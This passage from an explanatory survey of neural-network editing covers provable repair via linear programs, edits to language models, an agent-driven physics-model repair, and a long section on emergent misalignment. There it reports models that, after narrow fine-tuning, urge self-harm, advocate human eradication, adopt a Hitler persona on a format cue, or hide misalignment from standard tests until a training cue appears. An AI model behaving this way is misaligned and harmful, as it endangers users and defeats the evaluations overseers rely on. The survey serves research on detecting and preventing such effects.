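output at 1.5 = −1 − 1.5a + 1.5b + c

The conditions on these outputs form a linear program, which means minimizing a linear quantity under linear conditions. Standard solvers handle such problems efficiently. The change with the smallest total size is a = 0.6, b = 1.13 and c = 0, which gives outputs of −0.8 and −0.2.

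The same weights would fail in an ordinary network. The second unit would switch on at about 0.47 instead of 1, and the output at 0.5 would be −0.73. The decoupled network meets both conditions, but its output jumps from −1.6 to −0.47 at x = 1, where the original had no jump.

For a larger network, the program is

minimize the size of Δ subject to A_x ( f(x) + J_x Δ ) ≤ b_x for every listed input x

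Δ is the change to one layer, and J_x contains the rate at which each output changes with each weight in that layer. A_x and b_x express the correction, which for a classifier is that the right class must score higher than each of the others. The formula here is exact for a change of any size, unlike the second section's formula for side effects, which also used such rates but was accurate only for small changes.

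### Repair over whole regions

A developer may want a condition to hold for infinitely many inputs, such as every amount of fog between a clear photo and a foggy one. Sotoudeh and Thakur reduce these inputs to a finite list in three steps.

1. They divide the region into pieces within which no unit switches on or off. On each piece, the network is a linear function of its input.
2. They list the corners of every piece. A linear function sends a flat-sided region to another flat-sided region, so if the outputs at all the corners meet the conditions, so do the outputs in between.
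3. They run the linear program on the corners. The repair doesn't move the boundaries, so the same pieces remain valid afterwards.

In the example, suppose the output must lie between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. The corners are x = 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The solver checks x = 1 from both sides, because the repaired output could jump there. Lowering the first unit's weight by 0.2 is enough to keep the output in that range.

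Region repair requires piecewise-linear activation functions, such as ReLU, while repair at listed points doesn't. It divides the region into pieces on which the network is linear, and the number of pieces grows quickly with the region's dimension. Sotoudeh and Thakur could compute these pieces for lines in large networks and for two-dimensional slices in medium-sized ones.

### Three experiments against fine-tuning

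The first experiment used SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 weights. It classified 93.6 percent of ordinary test photos correctly, but only 18.6 percent of the repair set, which consisted of 752 unusually difficult photos. The second used a handwritten-digit classifier and 100 lines in its input space, each running from a clear image to a foggy version of it. The third used a 13,350-weight collision-avoidance network that broke a safety rule in some situations. The researchers repaired the network on ten two-dimensional slices of its input space.

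Drawdown is the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, on inputs unlike those in the repair set. Generalization is the gain in accuracy on similar inputs outside the repair set.

| Task and method | Conditions met | Generalization | Drawdown | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos, provable repair | All 752 photos | Not measured | 5.3 | 8 min |
| Photos, fine-tuning (two settings) | All 752 photos | Not measured | 13.4 and 15.4 | 2 h 33 min and 1 h 22 min |
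| Digits, provable repair of layer 2 | Every point on all lines | 42.9 | 2.4 | 11 min |
| Digits, provable repair of layer 3 | Every point on all lines | 46.0 | 5.9 | 18 s |
| Digits, fine-tuning, higher learning rate | All sampled points | 37.7 | 31.4 | 3 s |
| Digits, fine-tuning, lower learning rate | All sampled points | 60.0 | 3.2 | 2 s |
| Aircraft, provable repair | Every point on all slices | 94.7 | 0 | 21 s |
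| Aircraft, fine-tuning | All but 181 sampled points | 96.0 | 11.9 | Stopped after 1 h 18 min |

The aircraft result is the strongest evidence for provable repair. The original network was wrong on only three of the sampled repair points, and fine-tuning on those sampled points made the network worse on them.

The other comparisons favor provable repair less than they appear to in the table. For the photos, the researchers repaired ten layers separately and reported the one with the least drawdown. Repairing all ten in sequence took more than four hours. On the digits, fine-tuning with the lower learning rate generalized better than either provable repair, and its drawdown was close to the lower of theirs. It took two seconds but gave no guarantee for the points between its samples.

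More cautious fine-tuning, which changed one layer and stopped early, caused almost no drawdown on the photos. But the fine-tuned model classified at most 28 percent of the repair photos correctly.

### What the proof covers

If the solver finds a solution, the repaired network meets every condition at the listed points, or throughout the listed regions. No smaller change to the chosen layer of the decoupled network would do so. If the conditions have no solution, the algorithm proves that no change to that layer could meet them. For the 752 photos, this happened with two of the ten layers.

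The proof covers only the inputs specified in the correction. The worked example in the second section showed that limiting the size of the weight change doesn't limit side effects, so the low drawdown is an experimental result rather than a proven one. A developer who lists twenty paraphrases of a question has a guarantee for those twenty but still has to test any others.

In the aircraft experiment, the safety rule applies to a five-dimensional region, but the researchers could repair only two-dimensional slices of it. After the repair, 290 of 5,466 known violations outside those slices remained.

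### Methods that keep the ordinary architecture

A decoupled network needs two sets of weights and its own software to run. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) offers guarantees for ReLU networks but also changes the architecture. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) keeps the original structure by adding conditions to the linear program. For each listed input, every unit must stay on or off as it was before the repair. The boundaries where units switch on or off may still move, as long as they don't cross a listed input.

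In the small example, this means the second unit must stay off at 0.5. The smallest change to the same three numbers is then a = 0.6, b = 1.2 and c = −0.1, with a total size of 1.9 instead of 1.73. The boundary moves from 1 to exactly 0.5, and the output has no jump.

The additional conditions can also exclude valid repairs that would switch some units, so a program without a solution no longer proves that repair is impossible. Tao and colleagues' method can change one layer's weights and the biases (the constants added in each unit) of later layers. It handled large image classifiers such as ResNet152.

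Later work applied these methods to transformers, the type of network used in language models. *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers* (Nawas, Tao and Thakur) guarantees that the repaired model classifies listed images correctly. *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks Using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (Tao and Thakur, 2024) edits sentiment classifiers based on BERT, an early language model, so that small changes to an input do not change the result. *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao and Thakur, 2025) applies hard constraints to Llama 3 and Qwen 3, but the constraints govern how much each input word contributes to a prediction rather than what text the model writes.

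### Guarantees for language models

In *WARP*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) repaired BERT and the smaller DistilBERT on two classification tasks. Their program required correct answers on 47 to 108 misclassified texts and unchanged answers on another 200 or 800. Because the program relied on a linear approximation, they checked the repaired models afterwards. The models classified all of these texts correctly, although 16 of those whose answers had to stay the same fell slightly short of the required margin.

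Accuracy on ordinary texts outside the list of 800 protected texts fell from 98 or 99 percent to between 84 and 93 percent. Without the protected texts, it fell almost to zero.

*FORGE* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to models that write text, with up to three billion weights. The aim was for the models to write less toxic continuations of prompts about different groups of people. For each prompt, the method works as follows.

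1. The model writes a continuation by always choosing its most probable token, and a classifier scores the toxicity of the text after each token.
2. When the score passes a threshold, the method finds the recent token whose removal lowers it most.
3. It tries the model's 30 most probable tokens in that position and sorts them into toxic and acceptable ones.
4. It calculates the smallest change to the last layer, within a restricted set of directions, that makes the best acceptable token score higher than the main toxic ones. Other conditions preserve the model's top choices on neutral prompts and earlier repairs.
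5. It keeps the change only if the toxicity of the full continuation doesn't rise by more than a small tolerance.

The calculation in step 4 is exact because the last layer computes each token's score as a row of its weight matrix W times the model's internal state h. The condition is

(W_acceptable − W_toxic) · h ≥ 0.1

This condition doesn't apply to other preceding texts, because they give a different h. The margin is also small, since a score difference of 0.1 makes the acceptable token only about 11 percent more probable than the toxic one. That is enough if the model always takes the most probable token, but a model that samples at random could still choose the toxic token often.

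On 1,886 new prompts, average toxicity fell by 71 to 90 percent, and perplexity on ordinary text rose by 6 to 20 percent. A version that replaced the exact conditions with an AlphaEdit-style projection reduced toxicity more on three of the five models and raised perplexity less on all five. In these tests, the proof for individual tokens didn't improve behavior on new prompts.

*Certified Mechanistic Edits* (Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha, 2026) shows why testing can't replace proof. For any finite set of test inputs, the paper constructs an edited network that passes every test but keeps the unwanted skill on some inputs between them. Three ReLU units are enough to make a spike that fits between neighboring test inputs and is zero at all of them. In a search through 160 small trained networks, three had edits that passed every test, but a solver found inputs on which the skill survived. The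 theorem covers tests that choose their inputs by a fixed rule and observe only the outputs, so it doesn't apply to random testing.

Uddin and colleagues also proved that an edit removed one skill and preserved another across whole regions of input. Their exact method worked on a transformer with internal states of only eight numbers, but it exceeded the time limit on some slightly larger configurations. A looser method worked on a two-layer transformer with states of 64 numbers, but the region it certified was so small that replacing a single token moves the input about 324 times as far as the region's radius.

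These proofs also need an exactly defined skill, such as adding two numbers correctly, and the Python rule from the first section has no exact definition. *BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) certifies a bound on how far a modified part of the network can drift from the original, in models as large as Llama-3.2-3B. Uddin and colleagues point out that such a bound doesn't show whether an unwanted skill is gone.

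### Three ways to repair one fault in a physics model

A developer can also calculate a targeted weight change without any proof. *Weight-space programming and mechanistic interpretability for model editing in particle physics* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and Petersen, November 2026) compared such a change with two alternatives. The model, OmniLearned, classifies jets, the sprays of particles produced in collisions. Its smallest version has 3.3 million weights.

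The researchers set the classifier to accept 80 percent of jets from W bosons. Adding a single photon with 0.1 percent of a jet's momentum lowered the acceptance rate to 54 percent, although such a weak particle should hardly matter. The training data came from several datasets, one of which included weaker neutral particles than the main dataset did. The model had apparently learned to treat such a particle as a sign that a jet came from that dataset. The researchers tried three repairs.

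- **Weight-space programming:** A language-model agent, Claude Opus 5.5, read the weights and calculated new ones without gradient training. It could make up to 50 queries about the model's behavior.
- **Fine-tuning:** Low-rank adapters reduced the response to weak particles, while penalties protected predictions on unmodified jets and responses to other changes.
- **Editing learned features:** A sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a long list of mostly inactive features, identified three features that responded to weak neutral particles. The researchers removed the corresponding directions from three attention heads.

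In the table, the remaining fault is the model's response to weak particles relative to the original model's. The other response is to real physical changes in a jet, and a value of 1 means it is unchanged.

| Method | Remaining fault | Other response | Parameters changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-space programming, median of three runs | 0.05 | 1.01 | 10,122 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.06 | 0.90 | 63,240 |
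| Editing learned features | 0.11 | 0.78 | 1,533 |

All three restored the acceptance of W jets to 78 or 79 percent, and accuracy on unmodified jets barely changed. Testing only ordinary accuracy would have missed the 22 percent loss of physical response. The edit that changed the fewest parameters had the largest side effect.

The repairs differed more when the researchers trained a new component to predict jet mass from the repaired model's internal states. Before the repair, one weak photon shifted the prediction by 10.6 GeV (a unit physicists use for mass). The shift fell to 1.1 GeV after either the agent's edit or the feature edit, but only to 5.0 GeV after fine-tuning.

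The agent's results varied between runs with the same instructions. The other response ranged from 0.93 to 1.01, and the 1 percent change is from the median run. The number of changed parameters ranged from 142 to 10,267. The distance from the desired predictions ranged from 0.08 to 0.23 times the original model's distance. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues conclude that one run isn't enough to trust the method.

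The form of the correction also affected the result. The agents in the table could look up the desired output for any jet, and they left a median of 0.05 of the fault in place. Agents that received only a description of the fault left a median of 0.14. The desired outputs were easy to produce in this case because the researchers could delete the weak particles and run the original model on the rest. Most corrections to a language model's behavior have no such simple rule for generating the right answer.

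## When does a narrow correction change a model's general conduct?

Most of the side effects so far concern facts, formats and abilities. Fine-tuning on one narrow subject can also change how a model treats people and what it recommends on many other subjects. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published the study in January 2026. Other researchers have since found broad changes after training on data that looks harmless, including ordinary business advice. The lower bound in the second section explains why plain fine-tuning can disturb other behavior, but not why the model would become malicious or politically slanted.

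### Insecure code and its controls

The dataset contains 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that has a security flaw. The users don't ask for flawed code, and the assistant doesn't warn them about it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the resulting answers from GPT-4o, which told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly, and advocated human eradication.

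The usual test has eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two controls from the original study. One kept the requests but replaced the answers with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had users openly request it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither control produced broad misalignment on the usual test. So the same insecure code had a different effect depending on what the request implied about the assistant's intentions.

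Training a model on wrong answers outside of coding can also make it misaligned. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained GPT-4o on wrong answers. In every field, wrong answers produced more misalignment than insecure code did, while correct answers produced none. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than absurdly wrong advice.

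*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions, which was 0.1 percent before training.

| Subject of the training data | After harmful examples | After correct examples |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| Law | 25.3 | 0.3 |
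| Medicine | 19.8 | 0.0 |
| Security | 26.3 | 0.1 |

Fine-tuning on secure code had about a third of the effect of fine-tuning on insecure code. Part of the damage may therefore come from the model losing some of its earlier safety training, which any fine-tuning can cause.

### Differences between models

Domingues and colleagues trained eight open-weight models on the same 13 datasets with the same settings. They measured eight kinds of misconduct, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content, and left out test questions from the same field as the training data. For each kind, they compared the rates before and after training:

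shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A shift of 1 means the model now misbehaves on every answer. The same rise in percentage points produces a larger shift when the behavior was already common. A rise from 10 to 20 percent is a shift of 0.11, while a rise from 60 to 70 percent is a shift of 0.25. This partly explains the large figures for deception, which had rates of 46 to 70 percent before training.

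| Model | Average shift | Deception | Change in capability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 |

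A model's size doesn't predict how much its general conduct changes. Ministral also lost ability, so some of its wrong answers may be mistakes rather than misconduct. The two newest models changed least. However, because one of them, Qwen3.8-27B, has an unusual architecture, the low-rank adapter reached the attention weights in only 16 of the model's 64 layers. Its near-zero shift may therefore reflect the adapter's limited reach rather than the model's resistance to change.

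### Broad changes from innocuous data

Betley and colleagues later found similar effects, which they called weird generalization, after training on harmless examples. Training on outdated bird names made a model answer unrelated questions as though it were the nineteenth century. Another dataset combined 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 personal questions whose answers matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favorite composer. All 90 questions asked for the same unusual answer format. After training, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31 percent of the time when a question asked for that format, and behaved normally otherwise.

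*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, by Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), describes an experiment closer to what a company might do. They trained two versions of GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with dry, factually defensible answers, which leaned right for one version and left for the other. Each version then moved in the direction of its training on other subjects, such as criminal justice and the environment. When asked eight neutral questions about what it thought of a particular group of people, the right-leaning version expressed extreme views in 28 percent of its answers, while the original model expressed none.

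The slant in these datasets was deliberate, but Graham and colleagues also built datasets that resemble commercial ones, where the slant is a by-product of the task. Fifty examples of workplace guidance in the style of an HR consultant produced a leftward shift 90 percent as large as that from the economics data. Sixty-two questions about business and finance produced shifts about three-quarters as large as those from the economics data in either direction. All these models stayed within one point of the original's accuracy on grade-school mathematics, so a capability benchmark would not have revealed the shifts.

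The size of the political effect is less certain than its direction. On an outside opinion survey, the model's partisan score started at 0.05 and moved only to 0.01 after right-leaning training and to 0.07 after left-leaning training. The shifts were also smaller in Gemma-3 and when the same economics answers had a conversational tone. Even training on the supposedly balanced economics answers moved the model to the right of its starting point.

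| Training data | Harmful or innocuous | Change on other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code; wrong medical, legal or car advice | Harmful by design | Harmful advice, hostility toward people |
| Facts that match Hitler's life | Each harmless, but chosen to imply Hitler | Hitler persona when the format matches |
| Outdated bird names | Innocuous | Nineteenth-century outlook |
| Unpopular tastes in art and music | Innocuous | Some harmful answers |
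| Defensible but slanted economics | Innocuous, deliberately slanted | Political shift |
| HR guidance and business advice | Innocuous, incidentally slanted | Political shift |

Training a model to stop refusing legitimate questions in one area, such as cybersecurity, can also make it refuse less in others. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, trained Mistral and Qwen models to stop refusing requests in either cybersecurity or safety, and measured refusals in seven areas. Refusals sometimes fell in unrelated areas such as bias, and the safety data had a larger effect. Adding a small set of examples from the affected areas largely restored refusals there while keeping them low in the target area.

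### Results that depend on the questions and the data

The eight usual questions can miss a broad change. In the tests by Domingues and colleagues, fine-tuning on insecure code produced a misalignment rate of 0.00 on those questions, averaged over eight models, even though discrimination shifted by 0.18. Fine-tuning on incorrect financial advice produced a rate of 0.18, slightly higher than fine-tuning on sycophantic answers did, but the sycophantic answers caused an average shift more than twice as large. Across all 104 fine-tuned models, the eight-question rate tracked the overall size of the change well, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but did not explain about 40 percent of the variation in the kinds of misconduct.

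Domingues and colleagues found zero for insecure code, and Kaczér and colleagues found 4 percent. These results don't contradict each other, because Kaczér's group used different models and a learning rate ten times higher. Domingues and colleagues also trained each model only once per dataset, so their results don't show how much another run would differ.

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, question how much the harmful content matters. They found that 5.9 percent of coherent answers were misaligned after fine-tuning on aesthetic preferences, and 4.5 percent after fine-tuning on scatological preferences. Both rates are slightly higher than the 4 percent for insecure code, although that figure comes from a different study. These results weaken the view that a model must see wrongdoing in its training data to become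 misaligned, but they don't explain why incorrect legal and security advice led to rates near 25 percent while correct advice had almost no effect.

Superficial features of the examples matter too. Wang and colleagues found that 200 benign examples removed the misalignment caused by insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage*, a July 2026 paper, also found almost immediate recovery at first, but traced most of it to the harmful and benign responses differing in length. The models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery when the lengths were equalized.

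Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained models on human-written chemistry answers from a question-and-answer site. The most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, but the most upvoted ones did too, to a lesser degree.

### A general change as the easier solution

Soligo, Turner and colleagues proposed in 2026 that a model becomes broadly misaligned because broad misalignment is easier to learn than misalignment in one field. As Kaczér and colleagues summarize the argument, the general solution needs a smaller weight change than the narrow one and is more stable.

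A two-weight example shows how this could work. Suppose a model's tendency to give harmful advice is 2g + n on medicine and 2g on every other subject, where g and n are weights. Training must raise the medical tendency by 1. It could do this by raising n alone by 1 or g alone by 0.5, but gradient descent from zero reaches g = 0.4 and n = 0.2, a shorter change of length 0.45. The tendency on other subjects then rises by 0.8, even though training targeted only the medical one.

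The example also suggests why a narrow solution might not last. Suppose a penalty keeps g at zero until n reaches 1, and the developer then continues training without it. The usual loss for text never reaches zero, so training keeps increasing the medical tendency, and each further step raises g twice as fast as n. Soligo and colleagues saw something similar in real models, where a KL penalty suppressed the broad change but a little more training without the penalty brought it back.

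This account requires the model to have something like g before the training starts. Wang and colleagues looked for it with a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network used in the physics repair in the previous section. Out of 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity rose most after training on wrong advice and added each one to GPT-4o's activations. Ten had a strong effect. Adding one of these, which they call a toxic persona, made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. They had trained the autoencoder on pretraining text, which suggests that the model acquired this feature long before it saw the wrong advice.

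Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini for wrong answers, and it became broadly misaligned. A reward, which is a single number, contains far less information than a written answer, so the broad behavior was probably easy for the model to learn.

Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrow alternative by training Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with five learning-rate schedules. None produced a model that fit the training data at least as well and behaved meaningfully better elsewhere. This fits the theory, but varying the schedule is a weak way to search for a different solution. Changing the data works better. When Dubiński and colleagues mixed harmful examples with similar harmless ones, the models learned a more limited misalignment. So the general change is easy to learn mainly when nothing in the data rules it out, which is the problem that C3PO's near-scope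 prompts address.

### Shared opening tokens

A chat model normally receives every question inside the same template, which includes a marker that opens the user's turn and often a fixed system prompt. The Piggyback Hypothesis, from June 2026, holds that these shared opening tokens carry the learned change to other queries. If training alters what the model computes at those tokens, the alteration can affect, through attention, how the model processes any question that follows them.

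If this is right, the wrapper should affect how strongly the change appears. The wolf experiment in the sixth section fits that prediction, since most of the learned preference disappeared when the default system prompt was absent. Zhang and colleagues provide indirect support. They found that fine-tuning shifted the models' activations in similar directions on training questions and unrelated test questions. The shifts were more alike when the activations for the two kinds of question overlapped before training. But they didn't separate the shared tokens from the content of the questions, so the overlap could come from either.

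The wrapper can't be the full explanation. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were for fish dishes with poisonous ingredients. The model never gave a misaligned answer when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The opening tokens were the same, so the content of the question must have made the difference.

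The natural remedy would be to penalize changes in the model's internal representations at the opening tokens. The closest method tested is LDIFS, which penalizes changes in activations at every token of the training examples. Kaczér and colleagues found that it had almost no effect on broad misalignment. It also left the narrow behavior fully intact, so the penalty may have been too weak. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a stronger penalty on the opening tokens alone would work.

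### A constant bias in activations

If every training example concerns the same subject, a model can lower its loss by representing that subject whatever the input. Minder, Dumas and colleagues found evidence of this in 33 fine-tuned models, including six with emergent misalignment (*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, 2025).

Researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 samples of web text unrelated to the fine-tuning data. For each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference between the two models' activations in the middle layer. When they added this average difference to the fine-tuned model's activations, the model wrote text that resembled its fine-tuning data. For example, a model trained on risky financial advice pitched high-growth stocks when asked for a joke. A language-model agent with access to these differences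 identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91 percent of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39 percent, even with ten times as many queries.

To test whether the bias helped models fit their training data, the researchers took three models that had learned false facts and replaced each activation's component along the bias direction with the original model's value. The loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three. The loss on web text fell in two, which suggests overfitting. In the third, a Gemma model, it rose slightly, but replacing other directions had a similar effect.

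This explains how narrow training can affect text on any subject, and it fits the political results, where a slant appeared in every answer. It's less convincing as an explanation of malice. The causal test used models with false beliefs about subjects such as baking and measured how well they predicted text. It didn't show that removing the bias makes a misaligned model behave well.

The three explanations could all be partly true. The general weight g in the example above could act through a constant bias that is strongest at the opening tokens. Domingues and colleagues point out that each explanation is based on different models, data and training settings, so the existing evidence isn't enough to choose between them.

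### KL penalties and ordinary data

A good remedy prevents the broad change without preventing the narrow one. To test this, Kaczér and colleagues treated the harmful narrow behavior, such as giving bad medical advice, as the behavior the developer wants to teach. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B as percentages of answers, averaged over the four datasets with a single run on each.

| Method | Misaligned, general questions | Incoherent, general questions | Narrow behavior learned |
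|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 18.8 | 18.1 | 35.7 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 1.3 | 19.2 |
| Penalty on activations (LDIFS) | 18.8 | 17.8 | 36.0 |
| Preventative steering | 0.8 | 4.1 | 22.8 |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5 | 14.0 | 34.6 |
| 5% random ordinary data | 2.2 | 18.5 | 35.5 |
| 5% selected ordinary data | 1.0 | 13.4 | 36.3 |

The KL penalty removed more than 90 percent of the broad misalignment but also about half of the narrow behavior. This is probably because the researchers measured the divergence from the original model on the fine-tuning examples, so the penalty opposed the change that those examples were meant to make. In another test, they gave arithmetic symbols new meanings. The model solved 30 percent of the problems after ordinary fine-tuning and none after fine-tuning with the penalty. The penalty did no harm when the task was to answer questions in Faroese, where accuracy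 was 45 percent with it and 42 percent without it.

A KL penalty on unrelated prompts avoids this conflict because the developer wants to keep the original model's behavior on those prompts. The replay method at the end of the fifth section, which added a KL penalty to ordinary text, mostly preserved learning of the new task. Kaczér and colleagues didn't test this version against emergent misalignment.

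Mixing in ordinary data preserved the narrow behavior best. The selected data did so with less incoherence than a random sample. To select it, the researchers compared how well aligned and deliberately misaligned models predicted each ordinary answer:

score = (loss of misaligned models − loss of aligned model) / (loss of aligned model + small constant)

The constant keeps answers from dominating the ranking just because the aligned model's loss on them was unusually low. The researchers used the highest-scoring answers, since these should give the strongest signal against misalignment. They also removed refusals, which otherwise dominated the list and made the trained models less coherent. The misaligned models used for scoring had not been trained on the dataset under test, so developers don't need to know in advance what the harmful data look like.

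Ordinary data is less effective against a political slant. When Graham and colleagues added one ordinary example for every economics example, the left-leaning model kept about half of its shift and still differed significantly from the original in all ten subject areas, while the right-leaning model differed in only two. Minder and colleagues substantially reduced the activation bias in models they had taught false facts by adding one unrelated text for every ten training documents. This removed the bias almost entirely in Llama 3.2 1B, but that model also learned the intended facts less well.

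### Inoculation prompting

An inoculation prompt is an instruction that calls for the unwanted trait during training. The developer adds it to every training example and leaves it out when the model is in use. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model normally learns both habits from such data. When it was trained with the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" and then questioned without it, it answered in English but still often used capitals.

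Adding the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." to the insecure-code training data greatly reduced broad misalignment, but the model still wrote insecure code without the prompt. The same prompt also worked for data on cheating at tasks and on unpopular artistic tastes. For insecure code, a prompt that described the code flaws worked too, but a similar-looking prompt that didn't mention them had no effect.

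Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the unwanted trait less surprising, so training changes the model's general behavior less. This is consistent with the formula in the second section, in which the size of a gradient step depends on the gap between the model's current probability and the desired one. If the prompt raises the probability of a Spanish word from 0.01 to 0.80, the gap shrinks from 0.99 to 0.20, and the step toward Spanish becomes smaller.

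The prompt therefore has to bring out the trait in the model before training. Wichers and colleagues (2025), who studied the same technique independently, found that prompts that elicit the trait more strongly before training suppress it better afterwards. They recommend simple prompts, because a wanted trait learned under an elaborate prompt may not carry over without it. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that the prompts often failed to elicit bad advice or misalignment at all, possibly because the models refused. Asking for a "villainous and wicked advisor" worked better.

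This could explain the weak result in the table, where inoculation removed less than half of the broad misalignment and kept 97 percent of the narrow behavior. In the 32-billion-weight version of that model, Kaczér and colleagues found that inoculation prevented broad misalignment effectively but also interfered with the narrow behavior.

### Preventative steering

Preventative steering applies the same idea to the model's activations. The developer first computes a persona vector, the average difference between the model's activations when a prompt tells it to be evil and when a prompt tells it to be helpful. During fine-tuning, the developer adds this vector to the activations in one layer:

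activation in training = normal activation + α × persona vector

The vector already supplies the trait, so the weights don't have to change to produce it. After training, the developer removes the vector.

Steering gave the lowest broad misalignment in the table, but only 64 percent of the narrow behavior remained. The loss ranged from almost nothing for insecure code to more than 80 percent for legal advice. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, normal training raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 66 to 91 percent, but with the vector at the strength used in the table, accuracy fell to 38 percent. Inoculation prompting and ordinary data caused no such loss.

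The method can have its own side effects. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three models on examples of sycophancy or hallucination, with and without steering against the trait. Without steering, the models showed the trait in 89 to 100 percent of cases. The table gives the percentage of cases in which they still showed it at the strongest steering setting, and the percentage of harmful requests from a standard test that they carried out.

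| Model and trait | Trait with steering | Harmful requests carried out, without → with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, sycophancy | 59.8 | 20 → 14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, sycophancy | 27.9 | 8.2 → 11.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, sycophancy | 76.4 | 48 → 48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, hallucination | 77.3 | 72.3 → 4.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, hallucination | 94.6 | 61.0 → 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, hallucination | 70.0 | 91.2 → 6.3 |

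Steering against hallucination changed refusals much more than it changed hallucination. Refusals mostly improved, probably because the hallucination data had weakened them and steering counteracted this. MMLU scores moved by at most 2.1 points as the researchers varied the steering strength, so the change in refusals did not show up there. Safety tests also gave conflicting results. With sycophancy steering on Qwen2.5-14B, compliance with unsafe requests fell from 67 to 61 percent on one test's scale and rose from 42 to 59 percent on another.

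### Misalignment that returns with a training cue

A remedy can also hide a broad change from the usual test. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the eight standard questions with an addition that resembled the training data. Models trained on insecure code got a system prompt telling them to write the answer as a Python string, while the control models, trained on data in which users requested insecure code for teaching, got a note saying that the answer was for a class.

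| Training | Model | Usual test (% misaligned) | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4o | Under 0.4 | 22.3 |
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4.1 | Under 2.1 | 31.2 |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats | GPT-4o | Near 0 | 0.4 |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near 0 | 7.1 |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4o | Near 0 | 0.3 |

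Models trained on a mix of ordinary chats and insecure code looked almost normal on the usual test, even when 90 percent of the mix was insecure code. The chats taught them to behave well in ordinary chat, but the coding format still brought out the broad misalignment. Training on ordinary chats after the insecure code worked much better than mixing the two, though it took 10,000 examples.

Inoculation prompts can themselves trigger the behavior they are meant to prevent. One inoculation prompt used with the Hitler data was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character." Without a system prompt, most of the resulting models rarely or never called themselves Hitler. With the inoculation prompt, they did so almost every time, compared with 31 percent for models trained without inoculation. Some also did so when told never to adopt unexpected characters. With a different inoculation prompt,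 only very similar wordings triggered the behavior, so the risk depends heavily on the choice of prompt.

On-policy training reduced the problem in GPT-4.1 but not in Qwen3-32B. After GPT-4.1 trained on its own deliberately wrong trivia answers, the inoculation prompt triggered misalignment in 11.6 percent of answers, compared with 21.6 percent after it trained on another model's answers.

Developers can get an early warning by putting a few training examples in the original model's prompt and asking about unrelated subjects. Graham and colleagues found that five examples usually showed which way a model's politics would shift, though fine-tuning shifted them further. The same check failed to predict the effect of training on insecure code, probably because the model's safety training was still intact. Developers therefore still need to test the model after training, and should include general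 questions in the format of the training data. For the Python rule, that means asking for advice on money or health inside a coding template as well as in ordinary chat.

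## Can a broad fault such as sycophancy be trained away without creating others?

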